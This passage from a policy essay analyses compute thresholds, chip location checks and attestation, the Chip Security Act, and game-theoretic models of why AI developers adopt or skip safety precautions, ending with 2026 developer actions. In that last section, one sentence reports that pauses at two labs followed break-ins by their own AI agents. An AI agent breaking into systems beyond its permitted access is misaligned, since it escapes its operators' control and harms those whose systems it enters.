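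Erben and colleagues agree that the link between training compute and capability has weakened. Models can now perform better by reasoning for longer during use, which adds nothing to training compute. Compute in initial training still predicts next-token accuracy fairly well and gives some indication of average performance across many tasks. But it doesn't reliably predict performance on a single task, such as breaking into a computer network, which may be what a regulator most wants to know.

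This is a good objection to treating compute as a measure of danger, but a weaker one to using it as a first filter. GPT-5 probably exceeded the EU's threshold even if it used less compute than GPT-4.5. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose one. Most other measures, such as test results, are available only after training.

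More efficient training makes the right threshold harder to choose. As developers learn to reach a given ability with less compute, regulators who want to catch every model with that ability have to lower the threshold. But as training runs grow, regulators with a limited staff have to raise it, or they will have too many models to examine. Erben and colleagues favor raising it and would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. An unusually efficient model could then fall below the threshold, so the Commission would have to be willing to use its power to designate such models.

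The objection also affects exchanges between states. If compute is a poorer measure of what a rival can do, the rival's compute figures are worth less. In the earlier example, the exchange stops being worthwhile once their value falls from 4 to below 3. The states could add test results to make the data more useful, but these would also reveal more.

Erben and colleagues suggest that a threshold could move automatically, for instance by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest known run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. But if a developer abroad had secretly used 2 × 10^27, the threshold would be a quarter of the intended 2 × 10^26. A regulator using such a rule would need figures from developers abroad, and would have a reason to offer its own figures in return.

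## Chip security features

A state that receives a rival's compute figures has no good way to check them, and a regulator that licenses the export of an AI chip may not know where the chip is a year later. Chip makers could build some of this checking into the chips. Security features could help reveal a chip's location, prove that it is genuine, or keep it from working outside set limits.

Companies that rent chips have their own reasons to want proof that a chip is genuine, so that feature could spread partly by itself. Location checks mainly serve the state that controls exports, and limits on use serve that state while making the chip less useful to the buyer. But Nvidia sells most of the world's advanced AI chips, so it can spread a feature by including it in its own chips, without any network effect.

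### Location from signal delay

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a short message. The chip signs a reply with its own secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second, so the time limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, this gives 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km.

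The chip may be much closer than 1,500 km, because light travels through optical fibre at only about 200,000 km per second, cables rarely run straight, and every router adds a delay. If routers took up 4 milliseconds of a 10-millisecond round trip and a straight fibre the other 6, the chip would be 600 km away. The server measures just the total time, so it can confirm only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

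Whether reply times can locate a chip precisely enough depends on how close the nearest border is. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China, because even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China.

Using several servers can narrow the area where a chip could be, because the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends combining methods where a user is close to a restricted country. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the location is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. At the speed of light,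 32 km adds only 0.2 milliseconds to a round trip.

The technology is fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, put the cost of the chip software at under $1 million and that of a server network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They report that a rudimentary version has already worked on Nvidia's H100 chips. The technology can't locate a chip during shipping or storage, because the chip has to be running and connected to a network.

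### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, a chip proves to someone elsewhere what it is and what software it runs. For example, a hospital analysing patient records on rented chips can use confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, so that the cloud company can't read the records. But first the hospital needs evidence that the chip has this protection and that nobody has altered it.

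Nvidia describes how Fleet Intelligence, its free service for monitoring chips, checks a chip's configuration. A program on the customer's machine gets measurements of the configuration from the chip, which signs them using certificates that trace back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service then compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Customers can run the check daily or on demand. It works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The older Hopper chips support the rest of the service but not this check.

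Passing this check shows that a chip is genuine and has an approved configuration, but not whether it is training a language model or forecasting the weather. A state therefore couldn't use the check alone to confirm a rival's compute figures.

The hospital benefits from attestation even if no other customer uses it. A common attestation format would add a network effect. Suppose 50 customers have each spent $200,000 on software that checks chips in the common format. A new chip maker that adopts the format can serve all 50 immediately, while one with its own format has to persuade each of them to spend another $200,000. Customers who use the format therefore attract chip makers to it, and vice versa, as with agents and tools that use MCP.

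Nvidia has less to gain from a common format, because anyone who wants to check AI chips will probably support its format anyway. Katz and Shapiro found that companies with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, which suggests that smaller chip makers or large customers would have to lead. Even with a common format, a customer that distrusts Nvidia would need an independent checker, because Nvidia issues the certificates, sets the expected values and runs the checking service.

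### Limits on use enforced in hardware

A chip could also restrict its own use based on information it holds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a chip that determines its location and limits its operation where export controls apply. Other designs might require a new licence every month or prevent a chip from connecting to too many others.

Buyers have little reason to want a security feature that can shut down their chips. Suppose a data centre earns $1 million a day, and its owner estimates a 2% chance each year that a mistake or a political dispute will shut it down for ten days. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, and the owner gets nothing in return unless accepting the feature is a condition of getting the chips.

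The risk to an importing state grows as more of its companies adopt chips that a foreign government could restrict. If one data centre in twenty uses them, the others can take over its most urgent work, but if all twenty do, the foreign government could stop them all with a single decision. Each company that adopts the chips therefore makes it riskier for the state to let the next one do so, which is the opposite of a network effect.

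### Who pays and who gains

| Feature | Chip maker | Buyer | Exporting state | Importing state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Pays for software and servers, and may lose sales | Gives up some privacy, but may get an export licence more easily | Gains most | May get more chips, but a foreign government learns where they are |
| Remote attestation | Pays for keys and a checking service, and has a more secure product to sell | Gains protection for its data | Can tell which chip is replying to a location check | Its companies gain, but depend on a foreign maker's certificates |
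| Limits on use | Pays for the design and may lose sales | Risks losing the use of its chips | Gains control | Loses control |

The exporting state gains far more from extending location checks to the last tenth of its exported chips than to the first tenth. Suppose there are a million chips abroad, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that speed. If the checks cover 90% of them, the other 100,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. At 99% coverage, the remaining 10,000 would need more than nine months.

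A cloud company may gain permission to buy advanced chips by adopting location checks. This is not a network effect among buyers, because a company in Malaysia gains nothing when one in Brazil adopts the checks. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), in November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at the reseller International Computer Concepts, said his company would adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if that helped customers get approval.

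Rudometkin also worried about the rules "vilifying an entire region". If officials judge risk by country, a careful company improves its careless neighbours' reputations as well as its own, so each company has a reason to leave the effort to others. If officials instead give faster approval to each buyer that accepts location checks, the buyer keeps the benefit. The exporting state can therefore remove much of the free-rider problem by assessing buyers individually when it issues licences.

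A chip maker has a legal reason to hesitate before adding features that report a chip's location. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under US rules Nvidia isn't responsible for what happens after a distributor resells its chips, unless it knows that the reseller intends to divert them. It must follow up warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning about them. Location data would produce many more warning signs, each of which might lead to an investigation or the loss of a customer.

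Chip makers and governments can also check where chips are without adding a feature to them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. If a tenth of an owner's chips had left the country, a request for 20 would include at least one missing chip about 88% of the time. The checks would require trained staff and secure storage at each office.

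### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced chips. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reports that the early text gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require them, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate". Chip makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) notes that this could bring Nvidia new compliance costs and reporting duties.

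Politicians have been much more willing than the industry to require chip tracking. A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it. Foster isn't a neutral source because he wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's later decision to require its own location software supports his account.

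The law might not add a new feature to any chip. Newsroom America lists three ways to comply under the draft: inspections, written assurances from companies, and signals from the chip. A chip maker that finds inspections cheaper could presumably choose them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the version congressional leaders cleared in December 2026 required location tracking or inventory monitoring. Allowing a choice of methods leaves room for better ones but makes the law less effective at spreading any one of them.

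Opponents argue that location features would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the harm could extend to allied countries. Any added software that communicates with outside servers carries this risk, though a read-only program that reports a chip's location is less dangerous than one that can switch the chip off.

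The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes says only that the bill doesn't require features that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which limits where a chip will work. A company could still add one voluntarily. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the Commerce Department would also spend a year studying further security features and could then require some of them. A foreign buyer might reasonably see location checks as a first step toward such requirements.

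The bill was still not law in early December 2026, but Eastland reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

### Adoption by a dominant supplier's decision

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional monitoring software that would let customers track power use, find overheating chips and spot faults early. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require the software at neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia will use the software to verify the identity and location of chips for US export checks, and will keep visiting customers' sites.

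Whether a neocloud complies depends on how much it needs Nvidia. Suppose it would earn $100 million a year with Nvidia's chips and $80 million with the best alternative, and the requirement costs it $5 million in extra work and lost customers. It complies, because it still earns $95 million with Nvidia. If a rival's chips improved until they earned it $97 million, it would leave. In both cases, its decision doesn't depend on how many other neoclouds comply.

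A dominant supplier can therefore spread a feature quickly, but only while it stays well ahead. Nvidia can refuse to sell its chips to a buyer, much as ports could refuse entry to tankers, and it has already done so in one case. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that the company had put the Singapore firm Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections were blocked (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

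Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips when Nvidia announced the requirement. This is some evidence of voluntary adoption, but it is mostly evidence that customers want to keep their machines running. The number is also small, since Nvidia itself operates hundreds of thousands of chips. Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company hasn't disclosed any penalty for refusing.

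The service's monitoring may have its own network effect. Nvidia plans to use anonymous fault data from all its users to predict failures, so the service would spot rare faults sooner as more companies joined. Companies that stayed out would get no warnings. Combining these warnings with location checks gives customers a reason to install software that also serves the US government. But customers who wanted only the warnings would still have a reason to ask for a version without the location checks.

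The timing makes it hard to call Nvidia's own decision voluntary. The company was under investigation over smuggled chips, and Congress was about to decide on the Chip Security Act. Nvidia may have been complying early with a law it expected, or trying to show that its own software was enough.

### China's objections and the H200

China has treated such features as a threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in the United States for exported chips to include tracking.

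Nvidia denied the allegation, and its December 2025 announcement repeated that its chips have no backdoors, kill switches or hardware tracking. Fleet Intelligence is compatible with that claim because it is software that customers install and can inspect. But the reassurance was stronger when customers could refuse the software. A Chinese official could now point out that it went from optional to required for foreign neoclouds within a year.

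Despite its distrust of American chips, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a more capable chip than the H20, in January 2026, according to Reuters sources cited by the Washington Examiner. Reuters described the decision as an attempt to balance China's need for AI chips against support for its own chip makers. Meanwhile, the United States was approving H200 sales to China case by case. Nvidia said in its latest earnings call that it had stopped selling the licensed H200, Eastland reports. Nvidia's halt doesn't show that Chinese companies no longer wanted the chips.

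China's approval suggests that an importing state will accept foreign chips it distrusts if it needs them enough. It doesn't show that China would accept a built-in location check, and each new American requirement gives China another reason to develop its own chips. Another bill attached to the same defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If it became law, American location checks would matter mostly in third countries such as Malaysia, where the aim is to stop chips from reaching China.

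### Hardware that rivals design together

China objects to features that the United States controls. If rival states designed the hardware together and could both inspect it, each might use it to check that the other was keeping an agreement to limit large training runs. Each state's adoption would then make adoption more valuable to the other, which is the strongest reason to think that chip security could have a network effect among states.

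Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each of two states if both can verify it, and installing the hardware costs each state 3. A state that installs the hardware gains 7 if its rival does too and loses 3 if its rival doesn't, so the critical mass for adoption is one other state.

Inspection could also partly make up for the states' lack of trust. Each could take random chips from the other's data centres and examine them in its own laboratories. If 1% of the chips had been altered, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Each state could also run its own servers for location checks instead of relying on Nvidia's.

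Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls offer a chance to test methods that international agreements may need later. The technical lessons could carry over, but a state that first encounters location checks as a way of keeping chips from it may find them harder to accept in an agreement between equals.

Even a little distrust could undo the gain. If a state believes there is a 10% chance that the hardware contains a hidden switch that would reduce its payoff by 40 in a crisis, its expected gain from joining falls from 7 to 3. If it puts the chance above 17.5%, it does better to stay out. Sampling helps only if inspectors can recognise an alteration, which is difficult in a chip with billions of parts. A simple monitoring device beside the chip might be easier to examine, though it would reveal less about what the chip was doing.

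Rival supply chains are a bigger obstacle. The agreement would have to cover the chips each state makes at home as well as those it imports. If even a tenth of a state's chips were left out, they might be enough for a very large training run. Each side would therefore want to count the other's production, which means letting inspectors see factories that both treat as strategic secrets. Older chips would also need monitoring, and they don't wear out quickly. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced only about 0.45% a year.

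Two states could start with a few new data centres that both agree to open to inspection. Neither would have to risk its whole chip supply on a shared design, and each could learn whether the other's inspectors found problems its own had missed. But they would still know little about the chips outside those buildings, so the trial could test the hardware long before it could verify a limit on training.

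## Safety obligations that bring adopters no coordination benefit

A way to verify limits on training is useful only if developers or states accept such limits, and they often have little reason to. An adopter loses time or money by pausing training, withholding a model, adding safeguards or securing a model's weights, while most of the benefit goes to others.

A serious counterargument is that if one careless developer could cause a disaster that hits everyone, developers may be in the same position as countries were when eradicating smallpox, where each country's effort was worthwhile only if the others made it too. The strength of this argument depends mainly on how likely developers think such a disaster is.

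### Who pays and who benefits

| Duty | Cost to the developer | What the developer gains | Who else benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training | Idle chips, late products and perhaps a lost lead | Time to find faults | Anyone the next model could harm |
| Withhold a model | Lost sales | Fewer lawsuits and less blame | Anyone the model could harm |
| Add safeguards | Engineering work and refused customers | A product that careful buyers prefer | Victims of misuse |
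| Secure weights | Staff, equipment and slower research | Protection of a valuable asset | People a thief could attack with the model |

Suppose that delaying a model costs its developer $30 million in sales and prevents $200 million of expected harm. Only $5 million of that harm would have fallen on the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers. The delay is well worth it for society, but it leaves the developer $25 million worse off. If courts made the developer liable for more than 15% of the harm, it would choose the delay without any other incentive.

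*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to states, which may also leave the spending to others. It notes an exception for a "privileged group" of actors with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. In the example, a state whose citizens would suffer 20% of the harm would order the delay alone, even if it counted the lost sales in full, because the delay saves its citizens $40 million. A state whose citizens would suffer 2% would not, because the delay saves them only $4 million. Large states are therefore the most likely first adopters, although the paper warns that great powers acting separately may still race each other.

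### Practices far from any sale

Cihon argued in 2019 that market forces are too weak to spread standards for fundamental research and other practices far from a transaction. Two costly standards that did spread help explain why. ISO 14001, the environmental standard, had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, and companies paid for certification partly to improve their reputation with environmental regulators. Carmakers follow ISO 26262, the road vehicle safety standard, because they need it to meet safety regulations and import criteria. In both cases, someone outside the company can ask for proof of compliance before giving it something it wants.

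Market pressure should be strongest for safeguards and weakest for pauses in training, because no buyer is involved during a training run. A bank that buys an AI model can test its safeguards before signing, although it will care more about leaks of its own data than about whether the model helps a stranger make a weapon. It can also ask how the developer secures its systems. But it can't reward a pause that it never hears about, and it can't buy a model that the developer withholds.

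A little evidence comes from safety research itself. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reviews ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of keeping a capable system's aims compatible with human values. Nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainties, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Writing about limitations takes a researcher an afternoon, while having another team repeat the work can take months. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share with an independent check could be as high as 28%. Still, the practice that takes less work is much more common, as Cihon's argument would predict.

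A critic of Cihon could point to the safety policies that leading developers have since written without any law requiring them. According to Mengesha, these policies contain firm commitments to halt or withhold deployment if required safeguards are missing. They show that companies will make commitments that could stop them from selling a product. But a company can rewrite its own policy when following it becomes expensive, so a better test is whether it keeps the commitment then.

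Cihon saw some hope for solving the problem because institutions can enforce standards that markets don't spread. But ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems despite its many certificates, so Cihon expected standards to be only part of the answer for AI.

### Technical and ethical standards among states

If free riding is the obstacle, rival states should cooperate more easily on interfaces and methods than on costly obligations. *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (von Ingersleben-Seip, 2023) describes a similar pattern. Technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards in transnational standards organisations, but governments are much less willing to work together on global ethical standards in international organisations.

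von Ingersleben-Seip explains the difference by three variables: who belongs to the organisation, which issues it deals with, and which "games" its members play, meaning the strategic situation they face. A preliminary empirical analysis supports the idea that all three matter. But the two cases differ in several ways at once. The technical standards come from experts and the ethical ones from governments, so the comparison can't show how governments would behave over a technical standard, or experts over an ethical one.

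States might also reject an ethical standard because they disagree with it. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that value-laden issues such as fairness are hard to codify through standards procedures across different legal systems. This is a different problem from free riding. Suppose some states propose a rule against AI systems that sort people by religion. A free rider would want every other state to obey the rule, and would obey it too if the others paid enough or punished violations. A state that rejected the principle would not want the rule even if every other state complied, and might urge others to refuse it. Enforcement can solve free riding, but when states disagree about the principle, it only imposes one state's values on another.

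The values explanation is convincing for fairness and privacy, but less so for the four duties in the table. No government wants its developers' models stolen. Governments are more likely to disagree about what a precaution costs and how probable a disaster is, and these disagreements can look like free riding to outsiders.

Companies also seem to treat the two kinds of standard differently. *Crafting an AI Compass* (Canayaz and Wang, 2024) found that technical standards, such as those for machine-learning methods and data exchange, encourage companies to invest, while frameworks for societal and privacy considerations discourage investment. This fits the view that companies see these frameworks as a burden. But this evidence is indirect, because a company can invest less and still comply.

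### A race between two developers

In a race, a careful developer may lose to a careless one. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models this as a contest between two developers over many rounds. In each round, they split a market worth b in proportion to their speed. Taking precautions costs c per round, and a developer that skips them works s times as fast. The first to finish wins a prize, B, and if they finish together they share it. A race between careful developers lasts W rounds on average.

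A developer that skips precautions risks a disaster, with probability p, that wipes out everything it has gained. Its average payoff per round depends on both developers' choices:

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Take precautions | B/2W + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Skip them | (1 − p)·(sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | (1 − p)·(sB/2W + b/2) |

The next table uses invented values: B/W = 100, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

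| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Take precautions | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| Skip them, 60% risk of disaster | 61.0 | 30.8 |
| Skip them, 70% risk | 45.7 | 23.1 |
| Skip them, 80% risk | 30.5 | 15.4 |

At a 60% risk, each developer does better by skipping precautions whatever its rival does. Both skip them and get a payoff of 30.8 each, although each would get 51 if both took precautions. At 70%, a developer does better by taking precautions if its rival does too. But if it thinks its rival is equally likely to take or skip them, it still skips them, because it expects 34.4 from skipping and 25.8 from taking them. Under the same uncertainty about its rival, taking precautions becomes the better choice only at 80%.

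Han and colleagues studied a population of developers who tend to copy the more successful ones. When the prize is large and the risk lies between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), carelessness spreads even though it leaves the developers worse off. With s = 1.5, that range is 33% to 78%.

In the model, both developers are better off skipping precautions when the risk of disaster is below 33%. But it leaves out harm to anyone other than the developer that causes the disaster, including a careful rival. If a disaster also harmed the public, precautions could be worth taking overall at much lower risks, and the developers would still skip them.

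In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by copying each other's last move. Han and colleagues found that this strategy did not make the race safer, probably because the final prize is so large that retaliation along the way hardly matters. A promise to be careful for as long as a rival is careful may therefore do little for safety in a close race.

Careful developers can do more if they can slow a careless rival, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. If they can stop the rival completely, even if this also stops them, caution prevails wherever it benefits both developers. But punishment can hold back useful work where the risk is low. Han and colleagues found that rewards for careful developers, such as sharing knowledge or staff, avoid this problem.

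A government could also appoint private regulators to catch careless developers. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) added such regulators to the race and found that if the government pays only for catching unsafe conduct, a regulator good enough to deter everyone earns nothing, so it has no reason to stay good. They recommend always paying regulators except when they miss unsafe conduct they should have found.

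### Precautions that pay only if others take them

The race model leaves out the best argument for expecting safety duties to spread. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) begins with two airlines, each of which can screen the bags its own passengers check in but not bags transferred from the other airline.

In one of Kunreuther and Heal's examples, an airline that doesn't screen for bombs has a 20% chance of loading one that destroys its own plane and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline. Losing a plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening saves an average of 200, so it is worth buying. If the other airline doesn't, screening saves an average of only 180, because there is a 10% chance that the other airline's bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway. As a result, either both airlines screen or neither does, which Kunreuther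 and Heal compare to network effects.

They then turn to computer networks, where one infected machine can infect all the others. This is closer to an AI disaster that harms every laboratory. If each careless party causes the disaster with probability p, and the loss to each party is L, their formula gives:

value of protection = p·L·(1 − p)^m

Here m is the number of other parties that remain careless.

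Suppose there are ten laboratories. Each unprotected laboratory has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs every laboratory 100, and protection costs 6. The tenth laboratory's protection makes a difference only if the other nine cause no disaster. If none of them protect, the chance of that is 39% (0.9^9), so the tenth laboratory's protection is worth 0.39 × 10% × 100 = 3.9, less than it costs. The last column repeats the calculation with a 1% chance per laboratory.

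| Other laboratories protected | Value of protection, 10% chance | Net gain, 10% chance | Value of protection, 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | −2.1 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 5.9 | −0.1 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 |

At 10%, a laboratory gains from protection once five others have it, so five founders would be enough to bring in the rest. Until a sixth laboratory joins, each founder could save only 0.1 by dropping out. Heal and Kunreuther show in a more general model that the smallest group able to bring in everyone else is also the cheapest to win over.

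At 1%, the value of protection hardly changes and stays well below the cost of 6. Yet the laboratories would be better off if they all protected themselves, because each would pay 6 instead of facing the expected loss of 9.6 that comes with no protection. This is a free-rider problem that only enforcement can solve.

Enforcement would also differ. At 10%, a penalty of just over 2.1 would persuade even the first laboratory to protect, and the government could drop the penalty once every laboratory had done so. At 1%, the penalty would have to stay above 5 permanently, because without it any laboratory could save money at any time by abandoning protection.

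The argument is therefore strongest for people who think a disaster is likely. With a cost of 6 and a loss of 100, full protection can sustain itself only if each careless laboratory has more than a 6% chance of causing the disaster. At that threshold, ten careless laboratories would together have about a 46% chance of causing it. A cheaper precaution could spread at lower probabilities, but coordination would matter little. If each careless laboratory had a 1% chance of causing the disaster, a laboratory would buy a precaution costing less than 0.91 even if nobody else did, and would refuse one costing more than 1 even if everyone else had it.

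Laboratories may also disagree about the odds. If four of the ten believe the 10% figure and six believe the 1% figure, the six won't protect. Each of the four can then count on only three partners, which makes protection worth 5.3, so they don't protect either. Mengesha cites experiments with climate games in which investment collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold for catastrophe lay, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

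The argument also depends on Kunreuther and Heal's stated assumption that a second disaster adds nothing to the damage of the first. That is plausible for a disaster that no laboratory would survive, but much less so for cyberattacks or fraud, where each incident harms new victims. If the losses added up, protection at the 10% chance would be worth 10 to a laboratory whatever the others did, so all ten would buy it at a cost of 6 without needing to coordinate. At the 1% chance, none would buy it.

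Some precautions become less attractive as others take them. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of vaccination, where the last person has nobody to catch the disease from if everyone else is immune. Similarly, an AI laboratory might have little reason to search for a shared flaw if nine others are already searching and will publish the fix.

Securing weights is a special case, because it can divert thieves to other laboratories. Suppose a thief steals from one of ten laboratories, chosen at random from those that aren't visibly secure. The theft costs the victim 30, and security costs 6. If no other laboratory is secure, security is worth 3, which is less than it costs. If six others are secure, the thief has four targets left, and security is worth 7.5. Each laboratory that secures its weights therefore gives the rest more reason to secure theirs, although they don't rely on one another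 as telephone users do. The public gains little until the last laboratory is secure, because until then the thief still gets a model.

Kunreuther and Heal cite research on LoJack, a car-tracking device that thieves can't see. It reduces theft in general, but the people who install it get less than 10% of the benefit. Similarly, a laboratory has more reason to pay for defences it can advertise than for hidden ones that would make thieves cautious everywhere.

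### What developers did in 2026

If developers are free riding, we would expect them to take costly precautions only when they themselves benefit. If they see a shared danger that is worth guarding against only when others do the same, we would expect them to offer to act on condition that others do, and to follow quickly once some have started.

| Act in 2026 | Unilateral or conditional? |
|---|---|
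| Anthropic's revised pause policy, February | Conditional on its lead over competitors |
| Pauses at OpenAI, August and September | Unilateral |
| Pauses at Anthropic, August | Unilateral |
| Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators, September | Unilateral |
| OpenAI's pledge on embedded evaluators, September | A response to Anthropic's |
| Proposal to coordinate the pace of development, September | Depends on others |
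| White House accord, September | Joint and voluntary |

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This fits a worry about falling behind better than the logic of shared disaster. A company with a big lead can pause and stay ahead, but its pause protects the world only if the companies behind it are careful too. According to Mengesha, Anthropic also noted that it could lower required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them, which fits the shared-disaster logic better.

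The pauses in August and September did not depend on what rivals did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press (2026) reported that in late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

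These pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals. But both companies were responding to break-ins by their own agents. They needed to find out what had gone wrong, and another incident could have brought lawsuits or stricter regulation, so pausing had a large stand-alone benefit. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company with no recent incident would accept the same delay for the public's sake.

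On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own. ANI (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match that commitment and agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, posted that "Dario is right".

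OpenAI's matching pledge is the best sign in 2026 that one developer's precaution can encourage another's. OpenAI may also have been protecting its reputation, since refusing inspectors just after its main rival had invited them would look bad. Its pledge doesn't necessarily depend on Anthropic's, because OpenAI could keep its evaluators even if Anthropic sent its own away. Inviting evaluators also costs a developer far less than slowing development, which Anthropic did not promise to do unilaterally even though it was willing to go first on evaluators.

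On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. Signing together spared each company the risk of going first, which is necessary for a standard that depends on a critical mass of adopters. But controls and audits are a small burden compared with withholding a model, so signing is little evidence of whether the companies would accept a duty to withhold one.

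How well an accord of this kind could support more demanding duties depends on which column of the ten-laboratory table is more accurate. If the chance of disaster is 10%, six laboratories that could see one another complying would each have a reason to continue, so an auditor's report might be enough. If it is 1%, each would gain by quietly dropping the precaution, and an auditor would help only if a bad report harmed the laboratory. Mengesha suggests that developers could post bonds and forfeit them if they failed to act when their own declared triggers were met. In the example, a bond worth just over 5 would be enough if somebody had the power to collect it.
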